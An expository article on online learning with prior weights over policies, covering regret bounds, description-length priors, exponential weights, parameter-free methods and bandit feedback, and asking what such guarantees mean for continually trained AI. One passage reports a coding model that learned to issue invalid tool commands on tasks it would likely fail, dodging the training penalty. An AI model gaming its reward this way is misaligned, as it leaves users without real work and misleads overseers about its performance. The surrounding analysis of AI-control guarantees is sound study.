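# Online learning with a prior over policies, and what a simplicity prior would guarantee for AI

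## Regret, priors over policies and description length

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies learners who make decisions one after another and get feedback as they go. Its theorems make no assumption about where the data come from. The data may follow a fixed pattern, drift, or come from an opponent who wants the learner to fail. The guarantee is relative: the learner will do nearly as well as the rules on a list its designer fixes in advance. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) traces the model back to work by Robbins in 1950 and to algorithms that Blackwell and Hannan proposed later in that decade. Computer scientists took it up in the 1990s, partly under the name "prediction with expert advice".

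### The game and the score

The game lasts T rounds. In each round, the learner sees a context (the information available at that moment), picks an action, and then receives a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst).

A policy is a rule that maps everything seen so far to an action. The older literature calls it an expert, and the two words mean the same thing. A policy can be as dull as "always do the same", but nothing in the mathematics requires that. As Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, point out, an expert may follow a highly complicated strategy that depends on past outcomes, because the analysis only ever looks at the losses. A policy may even contain a learning algorithm of its own. The set of policies against which one compares the learner is the comparator class, and the learner's regret against a given policy is

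regret = (learner's total loss) − (that policy's total loss over the same rounds).

Suppose a learner forecasts "rain" or "dry" each morning after seeing the sky, which is the context. Its loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The comparator class has three policies: always forecast "dry"; forecast "rain" exactly when the sky is cloudy; and forecast whatever yesterday's weather was, with "dry" on the first day. The learner forecasts "dry" on the first day and on each later day copies the policy with the lowest total loss so far.

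| Day | Sky | Weather | Always "dry" | "Rain" if cloudy | Same as yesterday | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloudy | rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | clear | dry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | cloudy | rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | cloudy | dry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | clear | dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The learner's regret is 0 against "always dry", 1 against the cloud rule and −2 against "same as yesterday". Regret can be negative because a learner that switches between policies may beat any one of them. Many texts, including the one by Rakhlin and colleagues, report only the regret against the best policy in hindsight, which is 1 here. With a prior over policies, it makes more sense to report the regret against each policy separately, because the guarantee differs between policies.

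Copying the current leader worked well enough over these five days, but it is a bad method in general. Hutter and Poland repeat a standard counterexample with two policies. One has losses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the other has losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. In every round from the second on, the policy with the lower total loss so far loses 1. A learner that copies the leader therefore loses 1 in each of those rounds, while each policy loses only about half as much on average, so the learner's regret keeps growing by roughly one half per round. The usual fixes are to randomise the choice or to spread weight over all the policies, as the exponential weights algorithm does by shrinking each policy's weight according to its losses.

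The goal is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average excess loss per round goes to zero. Even then, a learner with low regret can perform badly. If every policy in the class is wrong half the time, a learner with zero regret may be too.

Regret compares policies "over the same rounds", and Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay from a wiki on AI alignment, separates two versions of this guarantee. In the easier version, the inputs and the rule that scores each possible action stay fixed, and the other policy is scored on them. In the harder version, the scoring rule may depend on what the agent did, as when an action changes the mind of the person who rates it. The two versions coincide in the toy game because the forecast does not affect the weather, but they can differ with human raters. The ordinary notion of regret belongs to the easier version, so it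 does not describe what would have happened if the other policy had been in charge from the start.

### Why an infinite class needs unequal weights

A policy's prior weight is a positive number assigned to it before any data arrive, and the weights of all policies must sum to at most one. A designer can treat N policies equally by giving each a weight of 1/N, such as one third each for three policies.

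Interesting classes are often infinite, though. Hutter and Poland mention polynomials of every degree, used to extrapolate a series of data points, and, at the extreme, all computable predictors. Both classes are countable if the polynomials have rational coefficients, meaning that their members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An infinite list can't be weighted equally, because any positive weight, however small, adds up to more than one after finitely many policies. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* notes that the weights must therefore become arbitrarily small. At most 1/w policies can have weight w or more, so no prior can give a weight of a thousandth to more than a thousand policies.

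The designer must therefore favour some policies over others. The simplest method is to base the weights on each policy's position in the list. Hutter and Poland offer weights proportional to 1/i² for policy number i, scaled so that they sum to just under one. A more principled method is to base the weights on the length of each policy's description.

### From code lengths to weights

Suppose that each policy has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones that describes it completely, such as a program in some programming language. The policy's description length, b, is the number of bits in its codeword. This length depends on the language, and the choice matters a good deal in practice. Turning lengths into weights requires a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another.

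The condition lets a reader tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. Roweis (2005), in *Uniquely Decodable and Instantaneous Codes*, gives an example of a code without it. If b stands for 11 and c for 111, then 111111 could be bbb or cc. Programming languages usually meet the condition without special effort. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that programs form a prefix-free code so long as every valid program must end with a halt statement or a closing bracket.

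Kraft's inequality says which lengths are possible. A prefix-free binary code with codeword lengths b₁, b₂, b₃, … exists if and only if

2^(−b₁) + 2^(−b₂) + 2^(−b₃) + … ≤ 1.

Roweis illustrates it with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111:

| Codeword | Length in bits | Weight 2^(−b) | Length in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 2.08 |

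The weights sum to exactly one, so this code has no room for a fifth word. Each codeword is a path down a binary tree, where a zero is a step to the left and a one is a step to the right. A codeword of length b ends at a node, and no other codeword can use the part of the tree below that node, which is a fraction 2^(−b) of the whole. Since no codeword begins another, these parts don't overlap, so their fractions sum to at most one. Shorter codewords take up more of the tree, and the word 0 alone takes up half of it.

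Kraft's inequality is thus the same condition as the one on prior weights. If each policy of b bits gets weight 2^(−b), the weights sum to at most one, even for infinitely many policies. Conversely, any set of weights with sum at most one yields a prefix-free code in which a policy of weight w has length −log₂ w, rounded up. Current machine learning work uses this equivalence. For example, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses it as the formal basis for interpreting a complexity measure as a prior.

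The minimum description length tutorial gives a simple code that covers all the positive whole numbers, so it can index an infinite list. The codeword for k starts with n zeros, where n is log₂ k rounded up, followed by a 1 and then k itself in n binary digits. The decoder counts the zeros to find out how many digits follow the 1. The thousandth policy on a list takes 21 bits this way, whereas a list known to stop at a thousand would need only 10. The extra 11 bits make it unnecessary to say in advance where the list stops.

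A simplicity prior gives more weight to policies with shorter descriptions. Using one doesn't require believing that simple policies are good. Grünwald, in *Lucky Ockham*, a talk for philosophers, prefers the word "luckiness". If the designer gave a high weight to the policy that turns out best, the designer is lucky and the guarantee is strong. Otherwise the guarantee is weak, but it still holds. A designer may also give a policy less weight because it would be useless, however likely it is to predict well.

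No choice of code can make every description short. The tutorial shows, by counting the available strings, that at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all n-bit sequences can have a description more than k bits shorter than n. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. Any code can therefore give short descriptions to only a tiny minority of policies, and the rest need about the full length.

### Bits and nats

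Regret bounds contain the logarithm of one over the prior weight, and usually the natural logarithm. That is so in the bound for exponential weights which Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, take as their starting point, and Hutter and Poland define their weights as e^(−k) from the outset. The unit that goes with natural logarithms is the nat. Since

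−ln 2^(−b) = b × ln 2 ≈ 0.693 × b,

one bit is about 0.693 nats. The factor is harmless in a rough argument, but it makes a difference of 30 per cent when one works out an actual bound.

### What the learner finds out afterwards

Under full-information feedback, the learner can compute after each round the loss that every policy would have had, including those it did not follow. Grünwald gives the example of two weather forecasters on Dutch television, Marjon de Hond and Peter Timofeeff, who each announce a probability of rain. A viewer who trusted one of them yesterday can still score both today, because whether it rained did not depend on whom the viewer believed.

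Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day and describes a simplified version of the scoring, in which a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. Subtracting each reward from 0.75 gives losses of 0 for acceptance, 1 for rejection and 0.75 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has expected loss 1 − p, which is lower than the loss of showing nothing exactly when p exceeds 0.25. Cursor learns whether the programmer accepted the suggestion shown, but not whether the programmer would have accepted a different one. The problem is slightly easier than a pure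 bandit problem because the loss of showing nothing is known in advance.

By the rule of thumb in Arbital's essay, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of policies if the learner can score policies it isn't using, and in proportion to the number itself if it has to try each one. Strings of 100 bits can describe up to 2^100 policies, which is about 10^30, while the base-2 logarithm of that number is only 100.

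### One million decisions

To compare guarantees, suppose a system makes one million decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and consider two policies it might be asked to match. The first takes 100 bits to describe, about a dozen characters of text. The second takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters, perhaps half a printed page.

| | Short policy | Long policy |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 100 bits | 10,000 bits |
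| In nats | 69.3 | 6,931 |
| Prior weight | about 8 × 10^(−31) | about 5 × 10^(−3011) |

Both weights are tiny, and no experiment could distinguish the second from zero. The bounds under full information depend on the logarithm of the weight, so they may still be useful. Over a million rounds, a regret of 10,000 would mean an average excess loss of 0.01 per decision, which many overseers could accept. A bound of one million or more would be uninformative, since no learner can lose more than that in a million rounds.

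Regret guarantees are relevant to AI because some systems now keep learning from their own decisions after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, releasing new versions as often as every five hours. Some AI safety proposals also depend on continued training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent would not cause egregious harm. One step, for which the paper invokes regret bounds, is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting upward, in a setting where a few mistakes do little damage. Such systems resemble online learners, which raises the question of which policies they are guaranteed to match. The resemblance is limited, because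 nobody trains a large neural network by keeping a weight for every possible policy, and the standard regret bounds for gradient descent, which people do use, require convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

Even a guarantee that held exactly would apply only to the recorded loss. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which its model Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty. This policy is simple to describe and did well on the recorded loss, but no user would have asked for it.

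What numerical guarantee does a simplicity prior give against a policy of a given length? And are the short policies, for which the guarantee is strongest, the ones an overseer would want the system to match?

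## Upper bounds when every policy can be scored

The standard method under full-information feedback is exponential weights, also known as Hedge. Every policy starts with its prior weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the learning rate η > 0 sets how fast the learner reacts. It then takes a weighted average of the policies' forecasts or, where an average makes no sense, picks one policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. If it picks at random, the bounds below apply to its expected loss.

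### The sum of the weights

The proof tracks W(t), the sum of all the weights after round t. Let wᵢ be the prior weight of policy i, let Lᵢ be its total loss over the T rounds, and let L be the learner's total loss.

1. At the start, W(0) ≤ 1, because prior weights sum to at most one.
2. At the end, W(T) ≥ wᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ) for every policy i, because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them.
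3. In each round the sum shrinks by the factor Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ), where pᵢ is policy i's share of the total weight before the round and ℓᵢ is its loss in the round.
4. Suppose this factor is never larger than exp(−ηℓ + c), where ℓ is the learner's own loss in the round and c is a constant. Multiplying over all rounds gives W(T) ≤ exp(−ηL + cT).
5. Lines 2 and 4 together give wᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ) ≤ exp(−ηL + cT). Taking logarithms and rearranging,

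L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ)/η + cT/η.

The left side is the regret against policy i. Large losses for the learner force the total weight down, but never below the weight policy i still holds. The prior enters only through line 2, so the argument works for any prior weights and for infinite lists of policies. We still need to find c, which depends on the loss.

### Three kinds of loss

Under logarithmic loss, each policy gives a probability to every possible outcome, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With η = 1, exp(−loss) is that probability. The factor in line 3 is then the weighted average of the policies' probabilities, which is the learner's forecast. So c = 0 and line 4 holds with equality, as Mourtada and Maillard remark. However many rounds are played, the regret is at most ln(1/w) nats, which equals b bits for a policy of b bits. The regret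 gets arbitrarily close to this maximum if the prior weights sum to one and all the other policies do so badly that their weights vanish.

A loss is exp-concave if, for some fixed η, exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the prediction. Concavity means the average forecast scores at least as well on this scale as the policies do on average, so again c = 0 and the regret is at most ln(1/w)/η. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) gives squared error between numbers in [0,1] as an example, with η up to 1/2. Mourtada and Maillard add that a cleverer way of combining forecasts allows a higher η for squared error, though not for logarithmic loss.

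For all other losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about averages of exponentials, gives c = η²/8. The bound becomes

regret ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8.

György and colleagues state it for finite classes with arbitrary initial weights and a learning rate that may fall over time. For a fixed rate, the proof above also covers infinite lists. A system that must choose an action usually belongs to this third case. For example, an editor must either show a suggestion or not. It can choose at random, but its expected loss is then linear in the probability of showing the suggestion, and linear losses are not exp-concave.

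The five-day weather game from the introduction is a small test case. If "always dry", "rain if cloudy" and "same as yesterday" have the codewords 0, 10 and 110, and η = 1, the learner's expected total loss is 2.05.

| Policy | Prior weight | Total loss | Share of weight after day 5 | Learner's regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dry" | 1/2 | 2 | 42% | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| "Rain" if cloudy | 1/4 | 1 | 57% | 1.05 | 2.01 |
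| Same as yesterday | 1/8 | 4 | 1% | −1.95 | 2.70 |

The cloud rule began with half the weight of "always dry" and overtook it within five days.

The three cases differ greatly over a million decisions. The last row of the next table uses the best learning rate for each policy separately, η = √(8 ln(1/w)/T), which gives a regret of √(T ln(1/w)/2).

| Loss | Bound | 100-bit policy | 10,000-bit policy |
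|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, in nats | ln(1/w) | 69 | 6,931 |
| Squared error, η = 1/2 | 2 ln(1/w) | 139 | 13,863 |
| Any loss in [0,1] | √(T ln(1/w)/2) | 5,887 | 58,870 |

### One learning rate cannot suit every length

The two entries in the last row need different learning rates. The 100-bit policy needs a rate of 0.0235, and the 10,000-bit policy needs one ten times as high, because a long policy starts with so little weight that only a high rate lets it catch up in time. But a high rate also makes the learner overreact to chance runs of losses. The term ηT/8 accounts for this overreaction and adds to the bound for every policy.

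| Learning rate | Regret to 100-bit policy | Regret to 10,000-bit policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0235 (best for 100 bits) | 5,900 | 297,000 |
| 0.0745 (in between) | 10,200 | 102,000 |
| 0.235 (best for 10,000 bits) | 29,700 | 58,900 |

A rate that is wrong by a factor r, in either direction, multiplies the bound by (r + 1/r)/2, which is about five for r = 10. On an infinite list, r has no upper limit. With any fixed rate, the regret bound grows in proportion to b instead of its square root. At η = 0.0235, the bound exceeds one million, and so is worthless, for any policy longer than about 34,000 bits. With the right rate, the bound doesn't reach one million until the policy is 2.9 million bits long.

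The first two kinds of loss don't have this problem, because the shape of the loss determines η and the same value works for every policy. Luo and Schapire (2015) similarly note in *Achieving All with No Parameters* that matching an unknown comparator is relatively easy under logarithmic loss and much harder under bounded losses.

Adjusting the learning rate to the data does not by itself solve the problem, because the designer needs to know how long the best policy will be, and nobody knows that at the start. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, describes AdaHedge, a variant of Hedge that adapts to the size of the losses without knowing their range beforehand. But its derivation starts from equal weights and replaces the part of the bound that depends on the comparator with its worst-case value, the logarithm of the number of policies.

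### Hutter and Poland's two levels

An early solution came in 2004 from Hutter and Poland, in *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights*, a forerunner of their 2005 paper. Their learner follows a single policy in each round, the one with the smallest value of

total loss so far + (k − q)/ε.

Here k = ln(1/w) is the policy's complexity in nats, q is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and ε is the learning rate. The penalty k guarantees that an infinite list of policies has a leader. The random bonus q protects the learner against sequences that would defeat it if it simply copied the leader.

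A learner who saw each round's losses before choosing would have regret of at most k/ε, because the largest value of q − k on the list averages at most 1, even if the list is infinite. The real learner chooses before seeing the losses, which adds at most about ε per round. This is because a shift of ε changes the tail of an exponential distribution by a factor of exactly e^ε, so one round of losses can change the chance of picking any given policy by at most that factor. The total, k/ε + εT, has the same form as the bound for exponential weights and the same tuning problem. With a rate of 1/√t in round t, the regret is at most √T × (k + 2). In the running example, this bound is 71,300 for the short policy and almost seven million for the long one, which is too large to guarantee anything.

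Hutter and Poland first tried to give each policy its own rate, √(k/t). This gave the imaginary learner the regret they wanted, but they could not extend the second half of the proof. So they grouped the policies by complexity, with group K containing the policies with k between K − 1 and K. One perturbed leader runs inside each group at a rate suited to that group. A second perturbed leader treats the groups as its policies and gives group K a complexity of only ½ + 2 ln K. The regret inside group K is at most 2√(2TK), and the regret of choosing among groups is at most √T × (2.5 + 2 ln K). Their sum is an upper bound on the regret against every policy at once. Its main term is 2√(2Tk), so the regret grows as √(Tb), and the learner doesn't need to know T or b.

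In the running example, the two levels guarantee a regret of at most 34,700 against the short policy and 255,700 against the long one. Both guarantees are weak, and the second is barely better than the 297,000 from exponential weights with the wrong rate. The improvement is larger for longer policies. Against a policy of 100,000 bits, the two levels guarantee a regret of at most 770,000, compared with 2.9 million for the wrong rate.

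Most of this weakness comes from the constants in the perturbed-leader analysis, and very little from using two levels. Suppose T is known and 22 copies of exponential weights run side by side over the whole list, with copy j using the learning rate that suits a policy of 2^j bits. A top level also runs exponential weights, treating the copies as its policies, with prior weights 1/(j(j + 1)) and a learning rate of 0.0057. Adding the bounds for the two levels gives 7,400 for the short policy and 60,800 for the long one, which is 25 per cent and 3 per cent above what the learner could guarantee if it knew the policy's length in advance. Not knowing the right learning rate therefore adds little to the bound, because a coarse grid of a few rates is enough.

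### Algorithms that need no tuning

Later algorithms drop the two levels and build the choice of rate into the weights. The shortest argument is that of Squint, by Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*. Let R be the regret against a policy and V the sum, over all rounds, of the squared difference between the learner's loss and the policy's. Squint places a prior on learning rates as well as on policies and chooses its weights so that the average of exp(ηR − η²V) under both priors starts at 1 and never rises. Imagine for a moment that only one rate is in play. A policy of weight w contributes w × exp(ηR − η²V) to the average, and since no contribution can exceed 1,

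ηR − η²V ≤ ln(1/w).

If η equals R/(2V), the left side is R²/(4V), so R ≤ 2√(V ln(1/w)). The ideal η differs from policy to policy, but a prior over η that puts enough weight near every possible value works for all of them. Koolen and van Erven analyse three such priors. The most practical one adds a term of order ln ln T to ln(1/w) and needs only one simple calculation per policy per round.

AdaNormalHedge, by Luo and Schapire, has no learning rate. It weights each policy by its prior weight times a function that grows roughly like exp(R²/(3C)), where R is the learner's regret against that policy so far and C is the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's losses and the learner's. A policy whose total loss exceeds the learner's by 1 or more gets no weight until the gap falls below 1. *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) had introduced weights of this kind, but with equal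 prior weights. AdaNormalHedge's regret against a single policy with prior weight w is at most √(3C(ln(1/w) + ln B + 1)), where C is at most the number of rounds T and ln B is about 3.1 after a million rounds. The number of policies does not appear in this bound.

*Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) derives the same kind of guarantee from gambling. The algorithm assigns each policy a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets in every round that the policy will beat the learner. Each gambler stakes a fraction of current wealth that depends on how often the bet has paid off so far. The learner follows each policy in proportion to its prior weight times the size of its gambler's bet. With these proportions, the gamblers' gains and losses, weighted by the prior, never add up to a profit. Their weighted wealth therefore stays at or below one dollar, so the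 gambler for a policy with prior weight w can never hold more than 1/w dollars. If that policy beats the learner by a total of R over T rounds, its gambler's wealth grows roughly like exp(R²/(2T)). Since this wealth cannot exceed 1/w, R can be at most of order √(T ln(1/w)). The exact bound is √(3T(3 + ln(1/w))). The algorithm needs to know T in advance. Restarting it with ever longer horizons removes that requirement but makes the constant larger.

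*The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) derives the coin-betting bound, with the same constants, from exponential weights with a suitable prior over learning rates.

| Method, with T = 1,000,000 | 100-bit policy | 10,000-bit policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, right rate for each policy | 5,900 | 58,900 |
| Exponential weights on two levels | 7,400 | 60,800 |
| Coin betting | 14,700 | 144,200 |
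| AdaNormalHedge | 14,800 | 144,200 |
| Squint | 18,700 | 202,600 |
| Hutter and Poland, two levels | 34,700 | 255,700 |

The bounds in every row but the first hold for both policies at once. The crude two-level scheme has the best worst-case figures, even though the other methods are later and more refined. AdaNormalHedge and Squint are still worth preferring when the data may be easy, because their bounds depend on C or V instead of T. If the 100-bit policy has a total loss of only 1,000 over the million rounds, the bound for AdaNormalHedge drops from 14,800 to below 900. If losses are independent from round to round and one policy beats every other by at least 0.1 on average, the expected regret against it stops growing with T, apart from a tiny term, and is about 2,200 for a policy of 100 bits. For the 10,000-bit policy the same formula gives 208,000, which is worse than the general bound,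 so this refinement helps with a long policy only if that policy is better by a wide margin.

Orabona and Pál also ran a simulation with 126 policies and 32,768 rounds, in which a few policies were better than the rest by 0.025 per round. The algorithms that need no tuning came close to or beat Hedge with its best learning rate in hindsight, and none was clearly ahead of the others. The experiment supports the claim about tuning, but it does not test a simplicity prior because all the policies had equal prior weights.

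These results can also be stated for nested classes, such as all policies of at most 10 bits, at most 20 bits, and so on. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020) write in *Open Problem* that, with full information, the learner can compete with every class at once. Its regret bound against the m-th class is the same as if it had known to use that class, except for an extra ln m under the square root. They also explain that the same repairs fail under bandit feedback.

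For methods that choose a policy at random, the figures are expected losses, averaged over the random choices. Hutter and Poland show that the actual total loss is rarely far from the expected total if the learner draws fresh random numbers in each round. For example, if the expected total is 100,000, the probability that the actual total differs from it by more than about 1,200 is at most 1.4 per cent.

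### Near-copies of a good policy

The bounds so far compare the learner with a single policy. They become stronger when several policies do well, which can be shown using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Compare the learner with someone who picks a policy at random in every round, choosing policy i with probability uᵢ. The KL divergence between u and the prior is Σ uᵢ ln(uᵢ/wᵢ), and it can replace ln(1/w) in all the single-policy bounds for exponential weights. The proof changes only in line 2, where an average over many policies replaces a single one. The coin-betting bound has a KL form with the same constants, and AdaNormalHedge has one with a slightly larger additive term. If u puts all its probability on one policy, the KL divergence reduces to ln(1/w).

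If u is spread over a set of policies in proportion to their prior weights, the ratio uᵢ/wᵢ for each policy in the set equals one over the set's combined weight. The penalty for the set in the upper bound is therefore the logarithm of one over that combined weight.

Suppose a policy's 100-bit description includes a threshold written to 20 binary digits, and the last ten digits hardly affect its decisions. Varying those digits gives 1,024 policies that behave almost alike. Each has weight 2^(−100), so their total weight is 1,024 × 2^(−100) = 2^(−90), and the bound on the learner's regret against their average is the same as for a single 90-bit policy. The effect is larger for long descriptions. If 9,000 of the 10,000 bits in the longer policy make almost no difference, the near-copies together have the weight of one 1,000-bit policy, and the ideal bound falls from 58,900 to 18,600. This bound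 is on regret against the average near-copy, so if the near-copies lose up to 500 more than the original policy, regret against the original is at most 19,100.

Koolen and van Erven expect such families wherever a designer builds policies by cutting a model's parameters into fine steps. Their quantile bound also applies when all policies have equal weight. If the learner only needs to match the best one per cent of policies, the complexity term is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however many policies there are. Rakhlin and colleagues reach a related conclusion without a prior. Their bounds replace the size of a class with a covering number, which is roughly how many policies one needs to imitate all the rest to within a given error. Under either approach, specifying a policy in needless detail does not loosen the bound as long as the details are free to vary, but the bound is no tighter for a policy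 that needs every one of its bits.

### Long lists and changing policies

None of these algorithms can update infinitely many weights, so Hutter and Poland suggest working with a finite part of the list that grows over time. For exp-concave losses, Mourtada and Maillard prove a regret bound for policies that arrive during the game. If m policies join in round τ, the regret against any of them, counted from that round on, is at most (ln m + ln τ + ln(1 + ln T))/η. With squared error, the bound is about 19 for a policy that joins alone in round 1,000 of a million. But a learner that adds one policy per round, in order of length, is too slow to reach a typical policy of 100 bits. In a million rounds it would only get through the strings of up to about 19 bits.

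The theory also covers policies that switch from one rule to another partway through. The description of such a policy consists of the two rules and the time of the switch, and specifying the time takes about 20 bits when there are a million rounds. As usual, the regret bound follows from the length of the description. Keeping a weight for every possible combination of rules and times would be impractical. György and colleagues avoid this with a method that turns any algorithm for the basic list into one that competes with switching policies. Its computing time grows only slightly faster than linearly in the number of rounds, if the designer accepts a regret that exceeds the best possible order by a logarithmic factor.

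### Where the bounds stop

There are up to 2^b policies with descriptions of b bits. Koolen and van Erven note that the classic bound for Hedge, of order √(T ln N) for N policies, is tight in the worst case. So if the policies' losses can vary freely, no algorithm can guarantee regret much below √(Tb) against every b-bit policy. A designer can favour some policies only by giving them more weight, which in effect shortens their descriptions. Koolen and van Erven knew of no general matching lower bounds for their own refined bounds, which depend on variances or sets of good policies.

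For two policies, the exact trade-off between the regret bounds against each is known. *The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) considers a learner that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and must keep its regret to at most r₀ against "always 0" and at most r₁ against "always 1". The paper determines every achievable pair (r₀, r₁), and the same pairs are achievable for any two policies with losses in [0,1]. For one round, the best pairs form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For T rounds, they form a line with corners that ends at (0, T) and (T, 0). Its other corners are the midpoints between neighbouring corners of the line for T − 1 rounds, counting end points as corners. Two rounds therefore give a corner at (½, ½), and three rounds give corners at (¼, 1¼) and (1¼, ¼). A learner that guarantees zero regret against one policy can have regret as high as T against the other.

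For large T, the corners merge into a smooth curve. The table shows some points on it for a million rounds. The last column gives the regret bound from the usual prior-based formula, √(T ln(1/q)) for a policy with prior weight q, when the regret to the other policy is the same.

| Regret to the other policy | Least possible regret to the favoured policy | By the prior formula |
|---|---|---|
| 399 | 399 | 1,384 |
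| 1,083 | 83 | 608 |
| 2,008 | 8.5 | 134 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 11 |

Favouring one policy adds little regret against the other. Allowing about 2,600 more regret against one policy reduces the regret against the favoured policy from 399 to less than one. The regret given by the formula with the logarithm of the prior is achievable but higher than necessary, and the relative excess grows as the prior becomes more lopsided.

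Koolen also shows that a regret of √(cT ln(1/q)) is achievable for both policies under every prior exactly when c is at least 1. Exponential weights achieves c = ½ for one policy when its rate is tuned for that policy, so no algorithm can always give both policies the regret each could have had alone. The conflict is small in absolute terms. If the prior weights are one in a million and the remainder, the ideal regrets are 2,628 and 0.7, and an algorithm that achieves 2,628 for the first policy can achieve 1.3 at best for the second.

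Putting a prior into a standard algorithm is not enough to reach these extreme points. *Prediction strategies without loss* (2010) studies how to get almost no regret against one special policy, and notes that concentrating the prior on that policy leads to regret of order T against the best policy. This is because the term ηT/8 in the bound for exponential weights applies even to a policy with nearly all the weight, so η has to be of order 1/T, and then the other policies can hardly ever catch up. The paper gives a different algorithm that avoids this problem. *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs* (2013) connects the two-policy problem to betting. The regret against the first policy corresponds to the most a gambler can lose, and the regret against the second corresponds to how much less the gambler wins than by always betting on one side.

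Koolen's paper leaves the exact trade-off open for more than two policies, but it shows how to combine two-policy learners into a larger one. The design that works is as unbalanced as possible. At the top level, a two-policy learner combines the policy with the smallest prior weight and a learner built in the same way from all the others. This recovers a regret of order √(T ln(1/w)) for any prior. A balanced knockout tournament performs badly because each level adds regret of order √T, which puts the logarithm of the number of policies outside the square root.

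Koolen concludes from the two-policy curve that, in certain games with logarithmic loss, every optimal trade-off corresponds to exactly one prior. Mixing the policies by that prior achieves the trade-off, so choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a set of guarantees. For bounded losses this correspondence does not hold, and code lengths are a convenient approximation to the best guarantees.

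## Bounds when only the chosen action is scored

Exponential weights uses the loss of every policy, but under bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. This is less of a problem if the policies all choose from the same small set of K actions. Suppose a system has ten possible responses in each round, and each policy is described by a string of 10,000 bits. There could be as many as 2^10,000 policies, but each must recommend one of the ten responses, so a single observed loss scores every policy that recommended the response the system gave. Researchers call this setting the contextual bandit problem.

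### Estimating the losses nobody saw

The standard algorithm is EXP4, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation with experts". In each round it does the following.

1. It adds up the weight behind each action. The probability p of an action is the share of the total weight held by policies that recommend it.
2. It draws an action with these probabilities and observes the loss.
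3. It estimates the loss of the chosen action as the observed loss divided by p, and the loss of every other action as zero.
4. It multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−η × estimate), using the estimate for the action that policy recommended.

Here is one round with three actions.

| Action | Probability p | True loss | Estimate if chosen | Average estimate | Average squared estimate | The same, times p |
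|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.36 |

The true loss of action 3 is 0.6, but its estimate is 12 in one round out of twenty and zero in the others. Although every estimate is wrong, their average is exactly 0.6, because dividing by p compensates for how rarely the learner chooses that action. The estimates are therefore unbiased, and a policy's estimated total loss over many rounds equals its true total on average.

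Estimates for rarely chosen actions are very noisy, though. The average squared estimate is the squared loss divided by p, and p can be tiny. This noise doesn't ruin EXP4's regret bound, because the bound multiplies each action's average squared estimate by p, which is small when little of the weight supports that action. The p cancels, so each entry in the last column is just the squared loss, and the column sums to at most K.

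### The bound with a prior

The proof for full information carries over with one change. There, the total weight shrank in each round by at least a factor exp(−ηℓ + c), where ℓ was the learner's loss. Since exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0, the same holds for the estimated losses if c is η²/2 times the sum of squared estimates weighted by p. That sum is at most K on average, so

expected regret ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηKT/2.

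*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves this for equal weights. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) states it for any prior, with a slightly larger constant.

If the designer knows which policy to tune for, the best learning rate gives a regret bound of √(2KT ln(1/w)). For a million decisions and K = 10, that is 37,200 for the 100-bit policy and 372,000 for the 10,000-bit policy, both 2√K, or 6.3, times the figures under full information. The number of actions matters as much as description length. With more than 72 actions, even this bound exceeds one million for the 10,000-bit policy and so guarantees nothing.

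As before, the two policies need different rates.

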